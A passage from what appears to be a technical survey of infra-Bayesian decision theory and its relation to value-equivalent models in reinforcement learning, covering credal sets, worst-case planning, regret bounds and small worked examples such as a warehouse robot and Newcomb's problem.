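$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

If at most 25 balls are red, a ticket that pays 1 for a black ball is worth 0.75, and a ticket that pays 1 for a red ball is worth 0. If the agent knows nothing about the proportion, each ticket on its own is worth 0, although the two together pay 1 for certain. No single probability distribution could give these values, because the two tickets' expected values would have to sum to 1.

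Kosoy points out that an agent that takes the minimum over the credal set gets at least the value it calculated, wherever in the set the truth lies. If the agent averaged over the set instead, it would be a Bayesian again, because the average is a single distribution, and it would have guarantees only for worlds that fit its prior.

### Laws and coarsenings

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a law, which assigns a credal set over histories to each policy. One way to build a law is to start with a set $\mathcal E$ of environments. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, each environment $\mu$ produces a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over histories. The law assigns to $\pi$ the smallest credal set that contains all of them:

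$$\Lambda(\pi) = \overline{\mathrm{conv}}\,\{\mu^\pi : \mu \in \mathcal E\}$$

For the warehouse robot, one law might be that driving into a clear aisle succeeds at least 90% of the time. This law places no restriction on the ceiling lamps, the dust or the people nearby. It is a coarsening of the full truth about the warehouse, meaning that it is true but incomplete.

Kosoy's answer to non-realizability depends on such laws. Kosoy accepts that the truth is outside the agent's hypothesis class, but expects the class to contain "a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth". The law must be non-trivial because a law that permits everything is true of every world but guarantees the agent nothing beyond the lowest possible reward. Kosoy imagines finding better laws by starting with a prior over complete hypotheses that are too complex to use, then replacing each with a simpler law that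 coarsens it.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans and cooks among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and most objects fairly well. People's behavior can be described only by a set of distributions, and may depend on how the robot has treated them before. The theory allows for this because the distribution can be a different member of the set at every step and can depend on the whole history.

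The agent still needs at least one true law in its class, so a weak realizability assumption remains.

### Choosing the best worst case

Given a law, the agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. Writing $U$ for the agent's total reward, this policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\mu \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[U]$$

An agent with several laws can give them ordinary prior probabilities. It then takes the minimum for each law and maximizes the weighted average of these minimums.

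A betting game shows how this differs from Bayesian choice. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, each have a 50% chance of being answered "yes", independently. A questioner asks one of them, and the agent can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A win pays 1.1 and a loss costs 1. The questioner knows the answers and can predict how the agent would bet.

Suppose a Bayesian assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with the answers. Each bet then seems to be worth $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$, so the Bayesian bets. If it would bet "yes" on both questions, the questioner can choose as follows, with each row equally likely:

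| Answer to A | Answer to B | Question asked | Result of betting "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | +1.1 |
| Yes | No | B | −1 |
| No | Yes | A | −1 |
| No | No | A | −1 |

The Bayesian wins only when both of its bets would have been right, so its expected result is $0.25 \times 1.1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$ per round. Any other pair of bets has the same expected result.

The infra-Bayesian agent also gives each answer a probability of 0.5, but it has Knightian uncertainty about how the questioner chooses. Its credal set includes the distribution in the table and a similar one for every other pair of bets. Betting therefore has a worst-case value of −0.475, while declining is worth 0, so the agent declines.

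The Bayesian loses because of a false assumption. A Bayesian that suspected a hostile questioner could also decline to bet, but unlike the infra-Bayesian, it would have to assign probabilities to the ways the questioner might choose. But by declining, the infra-Bayesian gives up an average of 0.05 per round if the questioner is choosing at random. The example also depends on the questioner predicting the bets. If the infra-Bayesian could toss a private coin after hearing the question, it would bet too, because it would win half the time whatever the questioner did, which guarantees an average of 0.05 per round.

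### Regret against a law

An infra-Bayesian agent may never learn enough to find the best policy for its true environment, so the theory measures its regret against what a true law guarantees instead. Appel and Kosoy consider an agent that makes $T$ decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If action $a$ has a worst-case expected reward of $f^M(a)$ under law $M$, the regret of an algorithm is

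$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) = \max_{\theta \,\models\, M} \Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \Big)$$

Here $\theta \models M$ means that law $M$ is true of environment $\theta$.

This benchmark can be much lower than the best possible result. Suppose a law guarantees an average reward of 0.7 for action a and nothing for action b, while a actually yields 0.8 and b yields 1. An agent that always chooses a gets more than the law guarantees, although it could have earned 1. If the class also contains a true law that guarantees 0.95 for b, low regret against that law requires the agent to earn about 0.95. More generally, an algorithm with low regret against every law in its class earns nearly the highest reward that any true law in the class guarantees, so its results depend on how informative those true laws are.

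The infra-regret is the expected regret under a prior over laws. Because the regret against a law is never negative, the infra-regret limits the regret against each one. For example, if the infra-regret is 0.5, the regret against a law with a prior probability of 0.01 is at most 50. Kosoy sees the prior as a way to require low regret against most laws while allowing more against complex ones, which take longer to learn.

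Infra-Bayesianism has a counterpart to the results that Bayesian agents get from a grain of truth. Suppose a countable class of laws is learnable, meaning that some family of policies has regret that vanishes in the long run for every law in the class. Then policies that minimize infra-regret also learn the class, provided that the prior gives every law nonzero probability. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the class is learnable, because otherwise one early mistake could rule out good outcomes forever, just as it could for a Bayesian agent.

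### An update that keeps the other branches

Kosoy explains in the first interview that updating a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member after an observation, can make an agent abandon its own best plan.

Suppose a robot is in one of two warehouses and has Knightian uncertainty about which. In both, a signal light is equally likely to be red or green. The robot chooses between the left and right doors only if the light is green.

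| | Reward in warehouse 1 | Reward in warehouse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 0 |
| Green light, left door | 0 | 0.6 |
| Green light, right door | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Before seeing the light, the robot compares two plans. Taking the left door on green is worth 0.5 in warehouse 1 and 0.3 in warehouse 2, so its worst case is 0.3. Taking the right door is worth 0.75 and 0.2, so its worst case is 0.2. The robot plans to go left.

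The light turns green. This provides no evidence about which warehouse the robot is in, but if the robot updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, it now compares only the two green rows. The left door has a worst case of 0 and the right door has a worst case of 0.4, so the robot switches to the right door. Its comparison no longer includes the 1 it would have earned in warehouse 1 after a red light, which had made a poor result there after a green light acceptable.

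The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing more than a probability distribution. Each member of the set becomes an affine measure, written $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which gives a reward function $f$ the value

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

The scale $\lambda$ records how probable the agent's current branch was, and the offset $b$ records the value of the branches it has ruled out. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the reward the agent would have received on those other histories. The update is

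$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

Both warehouses start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After the green light, both have a scale of 0.5. Warehouse 1 has an offset of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, while warehouse 2 still has an offset of 0. The agent then rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. Before rescaling, these are worth 0 and 0.5, so the agent divides every scale and offset by 0.5. Both warehouses now have a scale of 1, with an offset of 1 for warehouse 1 and 0 for warehouse 2.

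The left door is therefore worth 1 in warehouse 1 and 0.6 in warehouse 2, and the right door is worth 1.5 in warehouse 1 and 0.4 in warehouse 2. The worst case is 0.6 for the left door and 0.4 for the right, so the robot goes left, as it planned. If the set contained only one distribution, the offset would add the same amount to both options and would not affect the choice. The rescaled update would then be ordinary Bayesian conditioning.

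Kosoy acknowledges that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form, and considers the link to reinforcement learning the main new contribution. A drawback of the rule is that the agent must know what reward it would have received in situations that did not occur.

### Worlds that contain predictors

Since a law assigns a separate credal set to each policy, it can describe an environment that responds to the policy itself. But learning algorithms usually build hypotheses from actions and observations, and these hypotheses cannot refer directly to the agent's policy. Kosoy therefore treats the environment's prediction of the policy as Knightian uncertainty, and supposes that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever acts against that prediction.

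This strange hypothesis fits the agent's experience because the agent never sees a reliable predictor make an error. It also leads the agent to the right choice in Newcomb's problem, which is to take only the opaque box. An infinite reward can never be the worst case, so the agent values each policy as if the predictor had foreseen it. In a later version, Kosoy and Appel replace the infinite reward with an empty credal set, which represents a wrong prediction as impossible.

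The method fails if the agent has no chance to show that a prediction was wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the first behind when it sees that the second is full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent never gets to show what it would do if the box were full.

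### How quickly an agent can learn a law

Appel and Kosoy prove a general limit on regret. In their algorithm, an estimator predicts the outcome of every action in each round. The agent then randomizes among actions so that it either earns a good reward or learns something that helps it tell the laws apart. For every law $M$ in the class $\mathcal H$, their main theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$$

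The decision-estimation coefficient, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, measures how much regret the agent can have under laws that it cannot yet clearly distinguish using its data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimator's total error relative to a true law is at most $\beta$, and its total overestimate of the agent's rewards is at most $\alpha$.

The theorem needs a separate limit on overestimation because a forecast can be consistent with a law and still be too high. If a law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action whose actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 overestimates the reward without contradicting the law. Appel and Kosoy build their estimator as a simulated betting market. For each law, one bettor profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts keep contradicting it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the forecasts keep overestimating rewards. Total wealth is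 fixed, so no bettor can profit forever.

For a finite class, this gives $\beta \le \ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 12 for a thousand laws and 19 for a million, so considering many more laws adds little to the estimator's error. Whether the agent can then learn to act well depends on how fast the coefficient shrinks with $\varepsilon$. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and a good enough estimator exists, regret grows no faster than $T^{1-c}$ for some $c > 0$. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

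Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to robust Markov decision processes, where a law gives a credal set for each state and action instead of exact transition probabilities. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, regret over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the total reward per episode is suitably limited. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. These results concern how much experience the agent needs, and the algorithm may still need an impractical amount of computation.

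### When the learning is also computable

For an embedded agent, a guarantee that ignores computation has limited value. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, published in October, identify a case where the agent can learn efficiently. In each round the agent chooses an option $x$, which is a point in a ball, and sees an outcome $y$, which is a point in another ball. The reward is a known linear function of both. Each law consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy:

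$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

An adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the equations, and may change it every round. For example, a law might tie one component of the outcome to the agent's choice and leave another free.

The main theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, whichever law in the class is true. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a condition called transversality, which rules out cases where the solutions of the equations only touch the edge of the outcome ball. Near such a case, a tiny error in the equations could greatly change which outcomes seem possible.

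The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that fit its experience so far. It picks the option whose worst outcome looks best and repeats it until the average result falls too far outside the region, then enlarges the region to include that result. The agent is therefore optimistic about which law is true but expects the worst outcome under that law. It may never discover some outcomes that the law permits, which is harmless as long as the adversary never uses them.

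Small changes to the problem make it intractable. Finding the best option is NP-hard, even when the agent already knows the law, if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or if the options form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best option is easy once the law is known, but learning is still computationally hard. An agent with a coarse law can therefore have too much to compute even though it doesn't need a complete description.

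### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in 2026, for single-step decisions with finitely many outcomes. The agent can store a credal set in finite memory by keeping only the set's corners, since only they can determine a minimum. The update never creates new corners because it maps straight lines to straight lines.

In a first check, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when its set had a single member. It was then tested on two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out can change every round in unknown ways. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always picks arm 2 because its guaranteed minimum is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. At worst it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always picks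 arm 1 can lose 0.5.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it may appear. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be setting a trap.

Their test on Newcomb's problem does not involve learning either, because the researchers gave the agent all the rewards and the predictor's accuracy. The agent succeeds by comparing whole policies. The worst-case rule plays no part, since the agent knows exactly what each policy earns.

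The agent does learn in their last experiment, the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward:

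| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as one with the right prior. When most were safe, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so this corresponds to choosing that arm 99 times.

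A Bayesian would not need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. If the agent already knows which arm gives the higher reward, choosing it gains 0.4 in a safe world and, based on the reported figures, loses an average of 9.6 per pull in a risky one. The two balance when the chance of a risky world is 4%, so any Bayesian that put the chance above 4% would also avoid the arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage that nobody has to estimate this chance, but it stays cautious even if the chance is known to be tiny.

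Aryal and colleagues list other limits. The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and they leave tasks with several steps, continuous states and neural networks to future work. The agent's total regret also grows in proportion to time, whereas average regret per round shrinks towards zero under the theorems for robust bandits.

### Beliefs about which computations the world runs

The theory described so far separates the agent from its environment, and the two exchange only actions and observations. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes this separation. One reason is that an implausible hypothesis can be simple when it is stated in terms of the agent's own observations. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. From the agent's point of view, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black is only slightly more complex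 than ordinary physics. A physicist would find it absurd, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code and works out whether and where the universe runs that code, and with what inputs. The agent should expect to observe those inputs.

The agent decides whether the universe runs a program by comparing how the physical world would look under each possible output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.3 if the output is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1. These probabilities differ by 0.5, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.5. If the lamp behaved the same in both cases, the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

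This comparison requires Knightian uncertainty about what the program outputs, because an agent certain of the output could not ask how the world would look if the output were different. Kosoy says that the method breaks down with Bayesian hypotheses and implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

Physicalism extends infra-Bayesianism to some questions about the agent's own place in the world, but it is less developed. Kosoy and Appel prove basic properties of the framework but do not prove regret bounds. The framework also requires that an agent never consider a universe worse for running more computations. The agent must therefore treat the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, whereas people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the framework and knows of no solution without strange philosophical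 consequences.

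## How do the two proposals compare?

Decision-aware models and infra-Bayesianism both replace a full description of the world with a partial one. A decision-aware model keeps the values of policies and may be wrong about everything else, whereas an infra-Bayesian law keeps constraints that hold in the real world and leaves everything else open. In this table, proper value equivalence (PVE) represents decision-aware models.

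| | PVE models | Infra-Bayesian laws |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent's class must contain | A model that gives every covered policy its true value | A true law that guarantees a useful reward |
| What the theory guarantees | Planning finds an optimal policy, if the model covers every deterministic policy | Average reward eventually comes close to the benchmark or exceeds it, if the agent can learn the class |
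| Benchmark | The best policy in the real environment | The highest reward that any true law in the class guarantees |
| Does it depend on a reward? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Does it depend on a chosen set of policies? | Yes | No, a law covers every policy |
| What researchers have built | MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games | A small agent for single-step decisions |

### Exact values and safe limits

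Both proposals require the agent's class to contain something correct, but a law is easier to make true. PVE requires a model to give each covered policy exactly its true value, whereas a law can give a limit. If driving into a clear aisle succeeds 92% of the time, a model that predicts 90% is wrong, but a law of "at least 90%" is true. A designer who is unsure can choose a lower limit, though this weakens the guarantee.

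Laws also work better when knowledge is patchy. Suppose the warehouse robot knows the building well but knows little about the yard outside. Its model must still predict what happens there. If its value estimates for policies that enter the yard are off by up to 50, the bound of $2e$ allows a loss of 100, however accurate the model is indoors. A law can leave what happens in the yard unspecified. If the law guarantees 79 for the best policy that stays indoors, the robot can expect at least 79, although it may miss something better outside. Appel and Kosoy similarly criticize other methods that tolerate imperfect models, because these methods typically need a good approximation across the whole state space, and realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

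Decision-aware models have a much stronger practical record, but that record is weak evidence for the theory in the table. The guarantee requires a model that covers every deterministic policy, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is unreliable for policies unlike the one that collected its data. The infra-Bayesian agent follows its theory more closely, but the test problems are tiny. Aryal and colleagues report that it also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, where a one-state model with fixed rewards fails. Here too, the agent knows all the rewards in advance.

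### When ignorance costs nothing

There seems to be no direct published exchange between the two research communities. Aryal and colleagues, for example, relate their agent to robust reinforcement learning, imprecise probability and policy-dependent environments, but not to value equivalence. The link below comes from neither literature, but it uses definitions and results from both.

Suppose an agent knows only that its environment belongs to the PVE class for a set of policies $\Pi$. Every model $\tilde m$ in that class gives each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ its true value, so for any weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

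$$\min_{\tilde m}\, \tilde v_\pi \;=\; v_\pi \;=\; \sum_i w_i\, \tilde v_\pi^{\,i}$$

An infra-Bayesian agent that takes the worst case over the class and a Bayesian agent that averages over it both compute the correct value for each covered policy. Neither agent needs to know which model is true, as long as it considers only the covered policies and the reward stays the same. Grimm and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can plan with any model in a class that covers every policy.

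The equation holds even if the environment switches between members of the class, which matters because an infra-Bayesian law may allow the environment to behave differently at every step. It follows from a result by Grimm and colleagues that a model is PVE for $\pi$ exactly when a Bellman update with that model leaves $v_\pi$ unchanged. Updates with different members, in any order, therefore leave it unchanged too. (If the policy randomizes, the environment must pick the member before it sees the action.)

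Outside the covered set, the worst case and the average differ. In the open warehouse, the robot from the earlier example can go left in the loading bay to deliver a small parcel worth 5, or go right twice to deliver a large parcel worth 9 after discounting. In the blocked warehouse, going right in the bay ends the shift with nothing. The three policies other than going right twice have the same values in both warehouses, so a model of either one is PVE for the other under those policies.

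If the robot doesn't know which warehouse it is in, its choice now depends on how it handles that uncertainty. A robot that plans with the open model goes right, and gets nothing if the way is blocked. A robot that averages over the two warehouses goes right if it gives the open one a probability above 5/9. A robot that plans for the worst case goes left and gets 5 in either warehouse.

More generally, an agent that takes the worst case over a PVE class does at least as well as the best covered policy. The real environment is in the class, so the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the true value of every covered policy. An agent that plans with one arbitrary member of the class has no such guarantee, because that model may overestimate the value of a policy that isn't covered.

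Changing the reward removes the benefit even for covered policies. When the robot's two chargers have the same reward, the PVE class includes models with every possible probability of reaching the left one. If the reward then changes to 10 for the right charger and 0 for the left, the true value of a shift is 5, but the models' values range from 0 to 10. Because the worst case is 0, a cautious robot would take another job worth 3 instead of the shift.

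A law about where the robot ends up would remain true under the new reward, but it may be too weak to help the robot choose between jobs. The law "the robot reaches each charger at least 40% of the time" guarantees an average reward of 4, so the robot would turn down the other job. The same law with 10% in place of 40% is also true, but it guarantees an average of only 1.

### A law that keeps only values

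A proof by Appel and Kosoy brings the two ideas closer together. They want an algorithm that learns robust Markov decision processes, but the class of all such laws has infinitely many dimensions. They therefore replace each law with a simpler surrogate:

1. Find a deterministic policy with the highest guaranteed value under the original law. Let $V_h(s)$ be the reward it guarantees from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards.
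2. For the action this policy recommends in each state, keep only the constraint
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s')\,\big] \;\ge\; V_h(s)$$
3. Drop every constraint on the other actions, so that in the worst case they earn nothing and lead to the worst state.

If the original law is true, so is the surrogate, and both guarantee the same reward. An algorithm with low regret against the surrogates therefore has low regret against the original laws.

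The surrogate is decision-aware, although Appel and Kosoy do not call it that. Apart from discounting, its constraint is the PVE condition for a single policy, with "at least" in place of "equals". The PVE guarantee has to cover every deterministic policy because a planner may choose an uncovered policy whose value the model overestimates. The surrogate's constraint needs to cover only one policy because an agent that plans for the worst case has no reason to prefer the others.

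The surrogate is also small. For the robot with ten lamps, it needs 2,048 values and 2,048 recommended actions for each step of an episode, whereas a full transition model has 8,384,512 free parameters. But the surrogate is tied to one reward. It guarantees only that a certain policy earns at least a certain amount, and doesn't predict where the robot ends up. If the designer changes the reward, it no longer guarantees anything useful. Unlike a detailed law, one that is easy to learn may not work for many different rewards.

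### Do useful laws need too much detail?

A skeptic can object that infra-Bayesianism moves the problem without solving it. Vague laws are easy to write down but guarantee little, and a law that leads to good decisions may have to be as infeasibly detailed as a Bayesian hypothesis.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in driving into a clear aisle 90% of the time on a dry floor and 40% on a wet one, and the floor is wet on 1% of trips. The overall success rate is 89.5%. If wet trips occur at random and the robot can't predict them, the law "each trip succeeds at least 89% of the time" is true without any mention of water.

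Suppose a leak keeps the floor wet for a hundred trips in a row. In the framework that Appel and Kosoy use for their regret bounds, a law has to hold after every possible history. After a run of failures, the next trip's chance of success is close to 40%, so the law is false. The designer can lower the limit to 40%, which discards most of what the robot knows, or add the state of the floor to the law. With a thousand such hazards, adding the state of each one could become as demanding as building a full model.

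The infra-Bayesian answer is that a useful law can leave out far more than a complete hypothesis can. Appel and Kosoy argue that in rich environments, laws may be much easier to specify and learn than a full model, and Kosoy expects the agent's class to contain a non-trivial coarsening of the truth. Their surrogate supports part of this answer, because a law that lists only one policy and its guaranteed values gives the same reward guarantee as a robust decision process, however detailed that process is.

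However, the surrogate still needs a value for every state, and in the leaking warehouse the state has to include the floor. Much like a decision-aware model, infra-Bayesianism can therefore leave out whatever does not affect values, but has trouble when a great many details each matter a little. Unlike a decision-aware model, it can also ignore some of those details and accept a lower guarantee. Nobody has shown that a class small enough for an embedded agent contains a law good enough for a real warehouse, so the objection remains an open question.

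### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

Another complaint is that preparing for the worst makes an agent give up too much reward. Most of what people do not understand about their surroundings behaves more like noise than like an opponent. In the trap-bandit experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better arm even when nearly every world was safe.

Its defenders reply that the agent gets a guarantee in return for its caution, and that it is only as cautious as its laws. Appel and Kosoy give a self-driving car as one example. If its law allowed other drivers to do anything, the car would stay parked. But physics and common driving habits partly predict how other cars move, and a law that includes this knowledge leaves only the drivers' individual quirks unspecified. The agent can also take advantage of a friendly environment if some true law in its class describes the friendliness.

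Appel and Kosoy also have a technical reason for measuring regret against a worst-case guarantee. The usual benchmark in research on adversarial environments is the best choice in hindsight, but they cite a family of robust decision processes in which regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The worst-case benchmark avoids this result by setting a lower standard that an agent can meet.

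This defense works, but it leaves the designer with the difficult job of deciding which uncertainties get probabilities and which remain Knightian. The trap-bandit agent would have behaved like a Bayesian if it had been given an ordinary prior over safe and risky worlds. Caution makes sense when nobody can defend a probability, as with a predictor or a rival trader, but it is wasteful when good statistics exist.

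Planning with a single decision-aware model has the opposite fault, because the planner relies on the model's values even for policies the model was never fitted to. The link with PVE classes suggests that taking the worst case has no downside for policies whose values the agent already knows. For other policies, it keeps the agent from choosing overrated ones, but it can also stop the agent from discovering good ones, as when the robot goes left in the bay and never finds out whether it is in the open warehouse.

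### Keeping every model that predicts values well

Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, combine a set of models with decision-aware training, but they make the agent optimistic. Their algorithm repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Keep all the models that are consistent with the data so far.
2. Find the model in this set that promises the highest reward, and follow its optimal policy.
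3. After each action, record the value that the agent's current value function gives to the state that followed.
4. Find the model $\hat P$ that best predicts all the recorded values, and discard the models whose predictions differ too much from it.

A model $P'$ stays in the set if

$$\sum_{\text{past steps}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P'}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')] \Big)^2 \le \beta$$

where $V$ is the value function the agent was using at that step, and $\beta$ sets the tolerance. The test ignores any difference between models that does not change the expected value of the next state.

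Optimism solves the problem of the untried policy. A robot whose set contains only the open and blocked warehouses would go right, because going right yields 9 in the open model. Within one shift it would either deliver the large parcel or learn that the way is blocked. An infra-Bayesian agent can also be optimistic about which law is true and expect the worst only within that law. Although one more observation can rule out a wrong model, it cannot remove Knightian uncertainty about an environment that may change its behavior in the next round.

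Ayoub and colleagues prove that their algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero, even though its early value functions are inaccurate. When the true environment is a weighted mixture of $d$ known models, regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps grows no faster than $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of states, which is attractive for an agent in a large world.

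They tested the algorithm on RiverSwim, in which an agent must swim against a current through a chain of three to five states to reach a large reward. Optimistic agents, which explore deliberately, learned faster when they fitted their models to values than when they estimated the probability of each next state. But this decision-aware training did worse than estimating probabilities when the agents explored by occasionally acting at random.

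The guarantee assumes that the true transition model belongs to a family the agent already knows. This is ordinary realizability, and an embedded agent cannot count on it. A weaker assumption would be enough for the proof, although Ayoub and colleagues do not state it. The algorithm uses a model only to calculate expected values, so the family could leave out the true model if it contained one that gave the right expected value in every state, under every action, for every value function the algorithm might compute. Such a model would be value equivalent to the true one, but a small agent's family might not contain one either. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that a larger tolerance $\beta$ would extend the bound to families without the true model, but leave the details to future work.

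Related methods also start from complete models. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) uses errors in predicted values to bound the regret of posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) and to track how well the agent is learning. Arumugam and Van Roy point out that their version of Thompson sampling aims at an approximately PVE model if the designer supplies all deterministic policies and their value functions. A method better suited to embedded agents might apply the value test to laws instead of models, and discard a law when the agent does not obtain the values it guarantees. Appel and Kosoy take a step in this direction with their surrogates, but they do not address how to run their algorithm efficiently.
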